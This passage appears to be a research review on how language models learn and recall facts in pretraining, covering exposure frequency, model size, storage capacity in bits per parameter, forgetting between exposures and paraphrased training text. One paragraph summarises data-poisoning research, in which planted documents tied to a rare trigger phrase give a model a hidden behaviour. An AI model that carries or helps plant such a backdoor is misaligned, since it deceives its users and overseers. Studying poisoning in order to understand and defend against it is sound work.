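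The model learned many facts in the first 20,000 steps, but it learned the largest share in the last 20,000, when the learning rate was lowest. The timing varied by topic. The model learned the most facts about countries between steps 80,000 and 100,000, and the most about religion between steps 60,000 and 80,000.

Some exposures to a fact may also help the model learn it more than others. Among facts with more than 1,000 passages, those the model answered correctly had more passages that named both entities, instead of calling one of them "he" or "the 47th president". Among facts with ten or fewer passages, nearly every passage used the full names, whether or not the model learned the fact, so naming can't explain why the model missed so many of these facts.

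Frequency also predicts recall in languages other than English. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two across languages at six points in a training run. The correlation appeared early and grew stronger as training continued.

### Model size and topic frequency

In the broadest comparison, *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models, including some of the largest, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in the OpenAlex research catalogue, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32.

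The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with bibliographic databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gave a measure of recall quality from 0 to 1. One of the study's authors co-founded the service, so the other four validated it. The service agreed with human raters 94% of the time and never accepted an invented reference as real.

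The main analysis used 16 dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The fitted formula was:

quality = *σ*(1.48 × log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 × log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions and *S* is the number of works on the topic. The function *σ*(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone accounts for 42%, and topic frequency adds 18%.

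By these slopes, making the model ten times larger multiplies the odds, quality ÷ (1 − quality), by *e*^1.48, or 4.4. Making the topic ten times more frequent multiplies them by *e*^0.46, or 1.6. From a starting quality of 0.50, the larger model would reach 0.81 and the more frequent topic 0.61. By this formula, a topic would need about 1,650 times as many works to improve as much as it would with a model ten times larger.

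| Works on the topic | 4 billion parameters | 40 billion | 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.81 |

Because the curve is S-shaped, frequency matters most where quality is moderate. Going from 100 works to a million raises quality by 0.15 for the smallest model in the table and 0.41 for the largest. For a model that already knew nearly everything, frequency would again make little difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest average quality at 0.85, showed almost no correlation between quality and topic frequency, though it still scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout.

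Smith and colleagues chose this kind of formula to suit an account in which a network stores more facts than it can keep separate, but they did not derive it from that account. In that account, more exposures strengthen a fact's signal, and a larger network reduces the noise from other facts. The results are consistent with this, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

Publication counts are a poor measure of exposures. The training corpora were not open to inspection, so the team could not check that topics with more publications took up more of the training text. A topic with more works also has more separate facts to learn, not just more repetitions of each one. And because the models could give any references on a topic, ten famous papers out of a million were enough for climate change, while rural school dropout required recalling nearly a third of the 32 works. This difference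 could make frequency seem more important than it is.

Other errors work in the opposite direction. Random error in the measure of frequency makes its fitted slope shallower, so frequency will seem to matter less than it does, whereas the number of parameters is known exactly for these models. Larger or newer models may also have had better training data, and the formula would attribute the benefit to their size. The figure of 1,650 is therefore an unreliable comparison of parameters with exposures. Two models with the same number of parameters could also differ in quality by as much as 0.23.

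The formula's predictions are even less reliable for very large models. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, but their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Even the smaller figure is 80 times the size of the largest model used in the fit.

Citation counts measure exposure to a particular work more closely, because each citation repeats some of its details. The references that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter model, so the larger model recalled less famous papers. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in 100 generated references. Those with more than the median of 818 citations had an average accuracy score of 1.25, compared with 0.73 for the rest, and a regression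 on citation counts explained 56% of the variance.

### Changing the exposures

To show that exposures cause recall, researchers have to change the training data. Kandpal and colleagues removed every document in which the key terms of a selected question appeared together, which was 30% of the data, and trained a new model from scratch. A cut that large also changes the mix of subjects and the frequency of many unrelated words.

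Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, edited much shorter stretches of training. They identified facts that OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had just learned, early in pretraining. They then rewound training by 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, replaced some of the documents and trained again.

Removing documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, which meant replacing 0.5% to 4.7% of the text, lowered accuracy on the newly learned facts. Accuracy still stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always choosing the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either one, 17% to 44% of the text, prevented the learning completely. Moving documents that mentioned both from the next stretch of training into the current one led the models to learn many of the facts sooner. Accuracy on other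 facts hardly changed in any of these tests.

The edits show that recent exposures help cause recall, but that much of what a model learns about a fact comes from elsewhere, perhaps from earlier exposures or from documents that mention only one of the entities. A count of documents that mention both entities is also an imperfect measure of exposure, since only a fraction of them contained enough information to answer the question.

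The Hubble models provide a cleaner measurement, because Wei and colleagues decided at random how often each text would appear. They trained eight models, one for every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two corpora (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two conditions (with and without inserted texts). The texts included book passages, biographies of invented people and questions from standard tests. Before inserting them, the team searched the corpus for existing copies and removed those they found. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, although only some of these levels were used for the smaller collections. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger.

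One of their tests measures how well loss alone separates texts the model saw from texts it did not. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text that was left out, so 0.50 is chance and 1.00 is perfect separation. These are the scores for models trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | Biographies, 1 billion parameters | Biographies, 8 billion | Book passages, 1 billion | Book passages, 8 billion |
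|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy has almost no detectable effect on recall, and most of the rise comes between 4 and 64 copies. The smaller model needed 64 copies of a book passage to reach the score that the larger one reached with 16. Because the texts were assigned at random, the rise cannot be due to the repeated texts being easier to learn.

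A lower loss does not mean the model can state the facts. When a prompt supplied the rest of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens identified a missing detail with almost perfect accuracy after 16 copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was much lower.

### Count or share of the corpus

On nearly all the Hubble tests, the same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so the count alone does not determine what a model remembers. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus, and they recommend diluting sensitive text with more training data.

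Their result shows that 16 copies have less effect in the larger corpus, but not that share of the corpus is all that matters. If only share mattered, 80 copies among 500 billion tokens would produce the same memory as 16 copies among 100 billion. The extra copies might instead make up for only some of the dilution.

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey, gives a theoretical reason to focus on a fact's share of the corpus, arguing that the expected update from the fact at any training step is proportional to that share. This is correct for a single step, but the total over a run is proportional to the share multiplied by the number of steps, so it depends on the number of times the fact appears. If models never forgot, doubling the corpus with unrelated text would halve the average update per step, double the number of steps and leave the total unchanged.

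A fact's share of the corpus matters because memory fades between exposures. In the toy model of the previous section, the gain just before each new exposure settles at a level that depends on the gap, and more training at the same gap does not raise it. In Hubble, 16 copies come about 3,000 steps apart in the smaller corpus and 14,900 in the larger. OLMo-1B, which is similar in size to the smaller Hubble models, was estimated to lose all the gain from an exposure after about 9,500 steps, which is between those two gaps. The comparison is rough because the models and learning rates differ, but forgetting of this kind would produce the dilution that Wei and colleagues observed.

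Christoph and colleagues' results suggest that, under other conditions, the number of times a fact is mentioned can matter more than its share of the training text. They tested their models throughout training and grouped facts by the number of mentions so far. For the less frequent facts, accuracy at a given number of mentions stabilized fairly early. By the end of training, the models had seen twice as much text as at the midpoint, so ten mentions made up half as large a share of it. If share were decisive, accuracy at ten mentions should have fallen. This evidence is indirect because the models were also improving at language in general and the learning rate was falling, and either change could have hidden a drop in accuracy caused by the smaller share.

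Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to give a model a hidden behaviour, reports that models learn some simple associations from a nearly constant number of documents, whatever the size of the corpus. This could be compatible with Hubble for several reasons. An attacker can link the behaviour to a phrase that occurs almost nowhere else, so little other text interferes with the association, whereas a biography shares names, places and sentence patterns with millions of documents. If the model grows along with the corpus, its greater capacity may also offset the dilution, but Wei and colleagues kept model size fixed. Dilution may also have no visible effect on a test that records only whether the behaviour appears, because the score can already be at its maximum. In the table above, every score is 1.00 at 256 copies, even in the larger corpus.

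## Limited capacity and the frequency below which facts are not learned

Forgetting between exposures is one possible reason a model never learns a rare fact. Another is that its parameters can hold only a limited amount of information, so each fact competes for space with other facts and everything else the model can learn from its training text. This limit is called the model's capacity, and researchers express it in bits per parameter.

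### Counting knowledge in bits

A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and choosing among *D* of them takes log₂ *D* bits. If a person could come from any of 200 cities, identifying the right one takes log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. Identifying a birth date among 67,200 possible dates takes 16.0 bits. A model that partly knows the city, giving the right one a probability of one half, is one bit short of certainty, so it holds 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

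*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models only on invented biographies. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, which together held 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name. The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters, and the biographies covered 10,000 to 10 million people. For every exposure, software picked one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffled the sentences, so a model almost never saw the same text twice.

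After 1,000 exposures to each person, the models with the most to learn for their size stored just over 2 bits per parameter. No model exceeded 2.3, whatever its depth or width. After 100 exposures, the most any model stored was about 1 bit per parameter. The models could also use what they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they answered questions about the other half nearly as well as they completed the training sentences. Only models at the capacity limit did clearly worse, by a factor of 1.2.

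At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits. At 47.6 bits per biography, that is enough for about 294 million people, or nearly 1.5 billion facts if each biography contains five. If each fact had only 100 exposures, the model could hold about half as many.

It is far less certain how much real knowledge a model could hold, because nobody knows how many bits that knowledge contains. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits. Later in 2024, Lu and colleagues trained models on facts from the Wikidata database and estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about 1 trillion parameters. They trained the models for 50 to 200 passes over the facts, but their analysis indicated that recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes.

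The 2-bit figure held up when Allen-Zhu and Li changed the design of the model. Removing the feed-forward layers, which researchers often regard as where facts are stored, made no difference after 1,000 exposures, though it cut capacity by a factor of more than 1.5 after 100. Rounding each trained parameter to 8 bits had almost no effect, while rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model that used just 8.8% of its parameters for each token stored only 1.3 times less per parameter than an ordinary model. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes the same measurement on models that pass text through the same layers several times. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) reports that the extra passes did not raise capacity.

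Measured capacity differs for other kinds of data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of random tokens and found an average capacity of 3.5 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.8 at 32-bit precision. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so the models could only memorize them, and every bit stored about any token counted. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn how the sentences worked, but only names and attributes counted, which may explain much of the difference. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, 0.78 to 0.83 bits per parameter, for small transformers that memorized random labels, but describes these as the highest values observed rather than upper limits.

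Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters. They trained one-layer models on datasets of 45 to 49,920 random facts, with up to 40,000 exposures to each fact, and searched for the smallest model that learned them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But this result concerns the parameters outside the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each name. Each new person or place needed its own row, so the table grew with the data until it contained 99% of all parameters. With the table included, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on the six largest datasets. This is nearly the same figure that Allen-Zhu and Li found with one fortieth as many exposures, which suggests that 2 bits per parameter is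 close to the ceiling for this kind of fact.

Models trained on ordinary text also recall more facts when they have more parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use at any one time, as the biography experiments would suggest. Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. The relationship between size and accuracy is this neat partly because Li left out questions that a less capable reference model answered correctly and a more capable one got wrong.

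### A critical share of the training text

A model trained only on biographies can use all its capacity for them. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with educational web pages and varied the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. The biographies described 320,000 people with five attributes each, and the wording changed at every exposure. To test a fact, the team gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required an exact answer.

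A model with 70 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens at each of eight mixing ratios. Guessing would score about 0.4%. The accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography (approximate) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100 | 0.4% |
| 0.15 | 150 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 250 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 300 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 350 | 27.5% |
| 0.40 | 400 | 40.4% |
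| 0.45 | 450 | 58.1% |

To test whether the lower ratios gave the model too few exposures, Gu and colleagues extended the run at a ratio of 0.20 to 512 billion tokens, which brought each biography to about 3,000 exposures. Accuracy stayed near zero, whereas at a ratio of 0.45 the same model had learned more than half of the facts after 450 exposures.

The model had enough capacity for the biographies. Each person's five attributes take about 46 bits to store, so 320,000 biographies take about 15 million bits. That is roughly a tenth of the 140 million bits that a model with 70 million parameters should be able to hold. At a ratio of 0.8, the model reached 87%.

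The time needed for learning also rose abruptly. At mixing ratios above 0.4, training time was roughly inversely proportional to the ratio, as it would be if a model needed a fixed number of exposures to learn a fact. Below 0.4, the model needed more and more exposures. Gu and colleagues fitted a power law to the training time needed for 40% accuracy at ratios of 0.3 and above, then used it to predict the time at 0.25. The actual time was more than 2.9 times that prediction, and more than twice the prediction from an exponential curve, which rises faster.

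Model size had a similar effect. With the mixing ratio fixed, models below a certain size learned almost nothing about the biographies, while those somewhat above it scored over 60%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people scored near zero at mixing ratios up to 0.3 and about 80% at 0.4.

Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but this is weaker evidence. To save computing time, they trained the smaller model on only 2 billion tokens with 20,000 biographies, and the larger on only 1 billion tokens with 10,000 biographies. In such short runs, a low mixing ratio also means few exposures, which alone could have kept accuracy low.

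### Deriving the threshold frequency

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by assuming that a fully trained model uses its limited capacity where doing so lowers the average loss most. Here, a fact's exposure frequency, *f*, is the probability that a randomly chosen prediction in the training text depends on that fact. Each bit the model stores about the fact lowers its loss on those predictions by one bit, so each bit lowers the average loss by the same amount, *f*.

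Web text, by contrast, has diminishing returns. A small amount of capacity is enough for grammar and common words, and further capacity goes to ever rarer patterns. The usual approximation for the lowest loss on web text that a model with capacity *M* can reach is:

web loss = *C* + *A* × *M*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the loss that no model can avoid, and *A* and *α* are constants. Differentiating shows how much one more bit of capacity lowers this loss:

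value of one more bit for web text = *αA* ÷ *M*^(*α*+1)

Web text makes up 1 − *r* of the tokens, where *r* is the mixing ratio, so one more bit lowers the average loss over the whole mixture by (1 − *r*) times this amount. As long as that is more than *f*, the best use of every additional bit is web text, and the model learns nothing about the fact. A model with more capacity reaches the point where the two are equal. When *r* is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1, and the threshold frequency is approximately:

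*f* (threshold) ≈ *αA* ÷ *M*^(*α*+1)

All the biographies in the main experiments had the same frequency, so they crossed the threshold together. From that point, the ideal model uses all additional capacity for biographies until it has learned every one, and only then uses more for web text. The number of biographies learned would therefore jump suddenly.

Gu and colleagues fitted the web loss of their own models and found *α* = 0.283. If capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, a model ten times larger should have a threshold lower by a factor of 10^1.283, or about 19. To check this, they divided 10,000 biographies, which together made up 1% of the training text, into 100 groups with different frequencies and found the most frequent group on which each model scored below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, which gives a factor of about 14. If the threshold for one model is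 one part in 100 million of its training text, the threshold for a model ten times larger would be one part in 1.9 billion by the theory and one part in 1.4 billion by the measurement.

The formula can't hold indefinitely as models grow. If fact frequencies follow Zipf's law, lowering the threshold by a factor of 19 puts about 19 times as many facts above it, but the model's capacity has grown only tenfold. The derivation therefore works only while facts take up a small part of that capacity.

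Gu and colleagues also tested the relationship on published models, using PopQA and monthly visits to Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for frequency. For each model, they found the lowest popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. Within the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, this threshold fell along a roughly straight line when plotted against model size on logarithmic axes, though the slope differed between families. The line also held approximately across 30 models from several developers, and could be used to predict the thresholds of the OLMo models well. Its estimates of model size are imprecise, however. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4, and the estimate from its threshold was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

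Two theoretical papers describe the same competition for capacity. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) states that the information a model holds about arbitrary facts can't exceed its total capacity minus the capacity it uses for general structure. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides capacity among rules, arbitrary facts and incidental memory of which examples appeared in training. In its small experiments, more complex rules could increase the capacity a model needed to tell true facts from false ones, and larger models did better on both rules and facts.

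### Learning more by discarding facts

If a dataset's share of the training text is fixed, removing some of its facts makes the remaining ones more frequent. Gu and colleagues tried this with the 410-million-parameter model and 1.28 million biographies, at a mixing ratio of 0.2 and 32 billion tokens. They scored accuracy over all the original biographies, including those they had discarded:

| Biographies kept | Exposures to each (approximate) | Accuracy over all 1.28 million | Share of the kept facts learned (approximate) |
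|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280,000 | 50 | 0.4% | none |
| 800,000 | 80 | 1.2% | 2% |
| 720,000 | 89 | 39.8% | 71% |
| 640,000 | 100 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 320,000 | 200 | 23.5% | 94% |

Discarding 44% of the biographies raised accuracy from the level of guessing to 40%, while discarding 37.5% barely raised it. The best choice was to discard only enough to get above the threshold, because discarding more gave up facts that the model could have learned.

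The other way to raise the frequency of a fact is to state it in fewer words. Gu and colleagues collected about 275,000 real biographies from Wikipedia, with ten paraphrases of each, and used them in continued pretraining of a 410-million-parameter model at a mixing ratio of 0.1. They then added short entries that gave only a person's name, birth date and occupation, without changing the mixing ratio. When these entries amounted to 10% of the original biography tokens, each fact became about twice as frequent and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, each fact was three times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many. Keeping only half of the full biographies had also quadrupled the number of facts learned. In each case, the model's average score on five general tests fell by just under 2 percentage points, about as much as when it trained on the unaltered biographies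 and within the limit the team had set in advance.

Random removal discards some facts that the model would have learned anyway. In *Cram Less to Fit More*, Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) instead use the training loss to decide which facts to keep. They show that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, the model stores less than its capacity allows, and that very uneven frequencies make the shortfall worse. Their method therefore drops facts that the model is failing to learn and gives more weight to rare ones that it can learn, to limit the number of facts and even out their frequencies.

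On partly artificial data, this brought accuracy up to the capacity limit. On Wikipedia, a 110-million-parameter model learned 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training, and matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text. That match is a smaller gain than the more than tenfold difference in size suggests, because it implies that the larger model also learned only about 1.3 times as many of these facts as the smaller one did with standard training. The larger model was probably far below its capacity, and many of the facts may have had too few exposures for either model to learn them.

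### Forgetting or competition for capacity

Two explanations of the cut-off for rare facts are now available. In the explanation that Chang and colleagues proposed, a model can't learn a fact if the gain from each exposure disappears before the next. In the one that Gu and colleagues proposed, a fully trained model has better uses for its capacity. They often predict the same outcome:

| Change | If forgetting sets the cut-off | If competition for capacity sets it |
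|---|---|---|
| Longer training on the same mixture | No help for facts beyond the longest gap the model can bridge | No help for facts below the threshold frequency |
| Larger batches at the same learning rate | The model can learn rarer facts, because fewer steps separate the exposures | No change |
| A model ten times larger | Threshold frequency about 10 times lower | Threshold frequency about 19 times lower |
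| The same number of exposures, in bursts with long gaps between them | Worse learning | No change |

The failure after 3,000 exposures fits both explanations, but forgetting would have to be very fast to cause it. With Gu and colleagues' batch size of about 1 million tokens and a mixing ratio of 0.2, each biography recurs about every 150 steps. Chang and colleagues' estimates for OLMo-1B imply that forgetting is complete after about 9,500 steps. If the time to forget shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters, a 70-million-parameter model would still take several hundred steps. This comparison is rough, and Gu and colleagues used a higher learning rate than the one used for the larger OLMo models, which would speed up forgetting.

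The batch-size test is stronger evidence for competition. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model with half and twice the usual number of passages per batch. With the larger batch, a mixing ratio of 0.2 gives the same number of steps between exposures as a ratio of 0.4 does with the usual batch. If that number determined whether the biographies are learned, the model should have begun to learn them at 0.2 with the larger batch. Instead, learning varied with the biographies' share of tokens, and the differences between ratios were similar at every batch size. However, each passage has less influence on the update in a larger batch, so a smaller gain per exposure could have cancelled the benefit of shorter gaps.

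Comparing models of different sizes does not settle the question. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* found that the number of tokens a model takes to forget grows in proportion to its parameters, so a tenfold drop is expected if forgetting is the cause. The measured drop of about 14-fold lies between the two predictions. Discarding facts doesn't distinguish the two explanations either, because it raises the frequencies of the remaining facts and also shortens the gaps between exposures to them.

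Allen-Zhu and Li tested how irrelevant text affects the amount of useful knowledge a model stores. Useful biographies made up one eighth of the training tokens, and biographies of 100 million other people made up the rest. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the model held about 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without the irrelevant text. When the irrelevant text instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, the model lost nothing. The useful biographies made up the same share of the tokens in both cases, so neither their frequency nor the gap between exposures can explain the difference.

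Competition for capacity and forgetting could each explain this result. The 1,000 people take up hardly any capacity, which supports competition, but the model had little chance to store the 100 million either, since each appeared on average at most once or twice. Forgetting could explain the result because text the model already predicts well causes only small updates, which do little damage to its memory of other facts, while a constant supply of unfamiliar people keeps the updates large.

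Two other results from this test show that the irrelevant text mostly slowed learning rather than using up the model's capacity. Increasing the exposures from 100 to 1,000, while keeping the useful biographies at the same share of the tokens, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 1.3, measured against 100 exposures without irrelevant text. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss after 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker didn't change the gaps between exposures or the amount of information to learn, but it may have helped the model distinguish the two kinds of text.

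Huang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the gaps between exposures matter independently of frequency. In their OLMo runs, they also varied the spacing of the invented task, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The overall frequency was the same, but models did worse on the task when the gaps were longer. The theory of Gu and colleagues does not account for this effect because it includes only frequency. However, the task follows a general rule, so single facts may behave differently.

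The two explanations could also describe one process. The capacity theory describes the final state of an ideal learner, not the training that leads to it. A real model can shift capacity from biographies to web text only through updates that improve its predictions of web text and worsen its predictions of the biographies, which would look like forgetting in a test.

An experiment that varied the spacing of exposures near the threshold could test whether limited capacity or forgetting sets it. It would use Gu and colleagues' biographies at a mixing ratio just above the threshold, with a constant learning rate and the same number of exposures in every run. Each biography would appear at regular intervals in some runs and in bursts separated by long gaps in others. If capacity alone sets the threshold, the critical mixing ratio should be the same for both schedules. If forgetting sets it,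 the runs with long gaps should need a higher ratio, and the difference should shrink when the learning rate is lower. Each biography would have to be tested at the same interval after its last exposure.

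## Varied wording, and facts that are stored but not recalled

Repeating a fact makes a model more likely to encode it, but the model may still be unable to recall it. Suppose a biography always gives a person's birth date, then university, then employer, in the same words. After enough copies, the model can predict the employer from the words just before it, without connecting the employer to the person's name. If the order and wording change between exposures, the name is the only consistent cue, so the model has to learn to connect the employer to the name, as it will need to do when asked where the person works.

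### One wording or several

A year before their work on capacity, Allen-Zhu and Li tested this idea on 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, one for each of the attributes used in the later work, and only the first sentence gave the person's name. They trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?". They tested it on the same questions about the other half.

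When each person had one unchanging biography, the model predicted the first token of each attribute from the preceding words more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because they always came right after the name. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies, and no fine-tuning method made much difference.

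Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five in different words, with the sentences in the same order | 41% |
| Five in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

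The training settings were the same in every case, so extra training can't explain the improvement. Reordering the sentences helped more than rewording them. Repeating the person's full name in every sentence also helped.

To find where the model stored each fact, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal activity as it processed a biography. When the model had been trained on one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had been trained on five varied and reordered biographies per person, classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them, because the model had tied the facts to the person's name.

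Varied descriptions of some people can also make facts about others easier to recall. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about them. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books gave no such benefit, so the well-described facts have to resemble the rare ones. The web contains many varied biographies, so a model trained on it may be able to use a fact about an obscure person that it has seen in only one wording.

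Practice with questions has a similar effect. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into training from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had a single biography. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a related experiment, in which 300 test facts appeared only as plain statements while some of the other facts appeared in forms that request an answer. The test used a list format absent from training. Accuracy was zero when no facts appeared as requests, 38% when 5% of them did and 74% when 20% did. When paraphrased statements replaced the requests for 5% of the facts, accuracy was only 0.3%. Varied wording may have been enough in Allen-Zhu and Li's main experiment because the fine-tuning supplied the practice with questions.

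Varied training examples also helped in two experiments on models that were already pretrained. O'Neill and colleagues compared training on one repeated statement of an invented fact with training on restatements of the fact, questions about it and its implications. The varied examples gave higher strict accuracy on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Restatements and recall questions helped even when training included no worked examples of applying the fact.

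Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented events described either in terse fact sheets or in news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other styles. The models memorized the fact sheets almost completely, but training on fact sheets improved their answers to multiple-choice questions the least. Leaving out all the news articles or all the blog posts made little difference. There were far fewer fact sheets, so each was repeated more often in training, and we can't tell how much of the result is due to their style and how much to the extra repetition.

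### When paraphrases do not help

Chang and colleagues found that paraphrases gave smaller immediate gains than identical copies, although the gains from identical copies usually faded faster. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) attributes the conflict between their findings and those of Allen-Zhu and Li partly to batch size. Repeating the original text improved factual accuracy for about 20 exposures, then accuracy fell sharply. With nine paraphrases, accuracy kept improving for about 40 exposures. Once the batch size reached 256, however, repeating the original worked nearly as well. Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 sequences, while Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96.

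In the same experiments, paraphrases helped only models with at least 7 billion parameters and slightly harmed a 1-billion-parameter model. This size threshold can't be a general rule, because Allen-Zhu and Li's much smaller models gained a great deal from paraphrases. Chang and colleagues also used a different test, measuring only log-probabilities, not answers to questions.

### Encoding and recall in large models

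Large models train on far more varied text than a set of fixed biographies, but they too encode facts they can't recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured encoding and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A language model extracted the facts, wrote questions about them and used web search to discard ambiguous ones.

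One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test encoding, the team gave a model the article's text up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model then either continued the text or answered a question placed after it. It attempted each task eight times, and a fact counted as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers on either task were correct.

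The recall test supplied no article text. Two direct questions, worded differently, asked for the bassist, and two reverse questions asked which band he had formed. The model had to get more than half of its answers right on all four. The team ran this test with and without reasoning, the text that a model generates before its answer, but always tested encoding without it. These are the results for six of the models, as shares of all facts:

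| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but not recalled either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

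Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% and 34% without reasoning (the paper's introduction gives 25% to 33%). Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than encoding, now limits how many factual questions such models can answer.

The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four recall tasks. GPT-5 failed the recall test without reasoning for about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but failed the two direct questions for only 17%. The encoding tasks also supply about 100 words of context, which may help a model work out the answer as well as remember it, although the team tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

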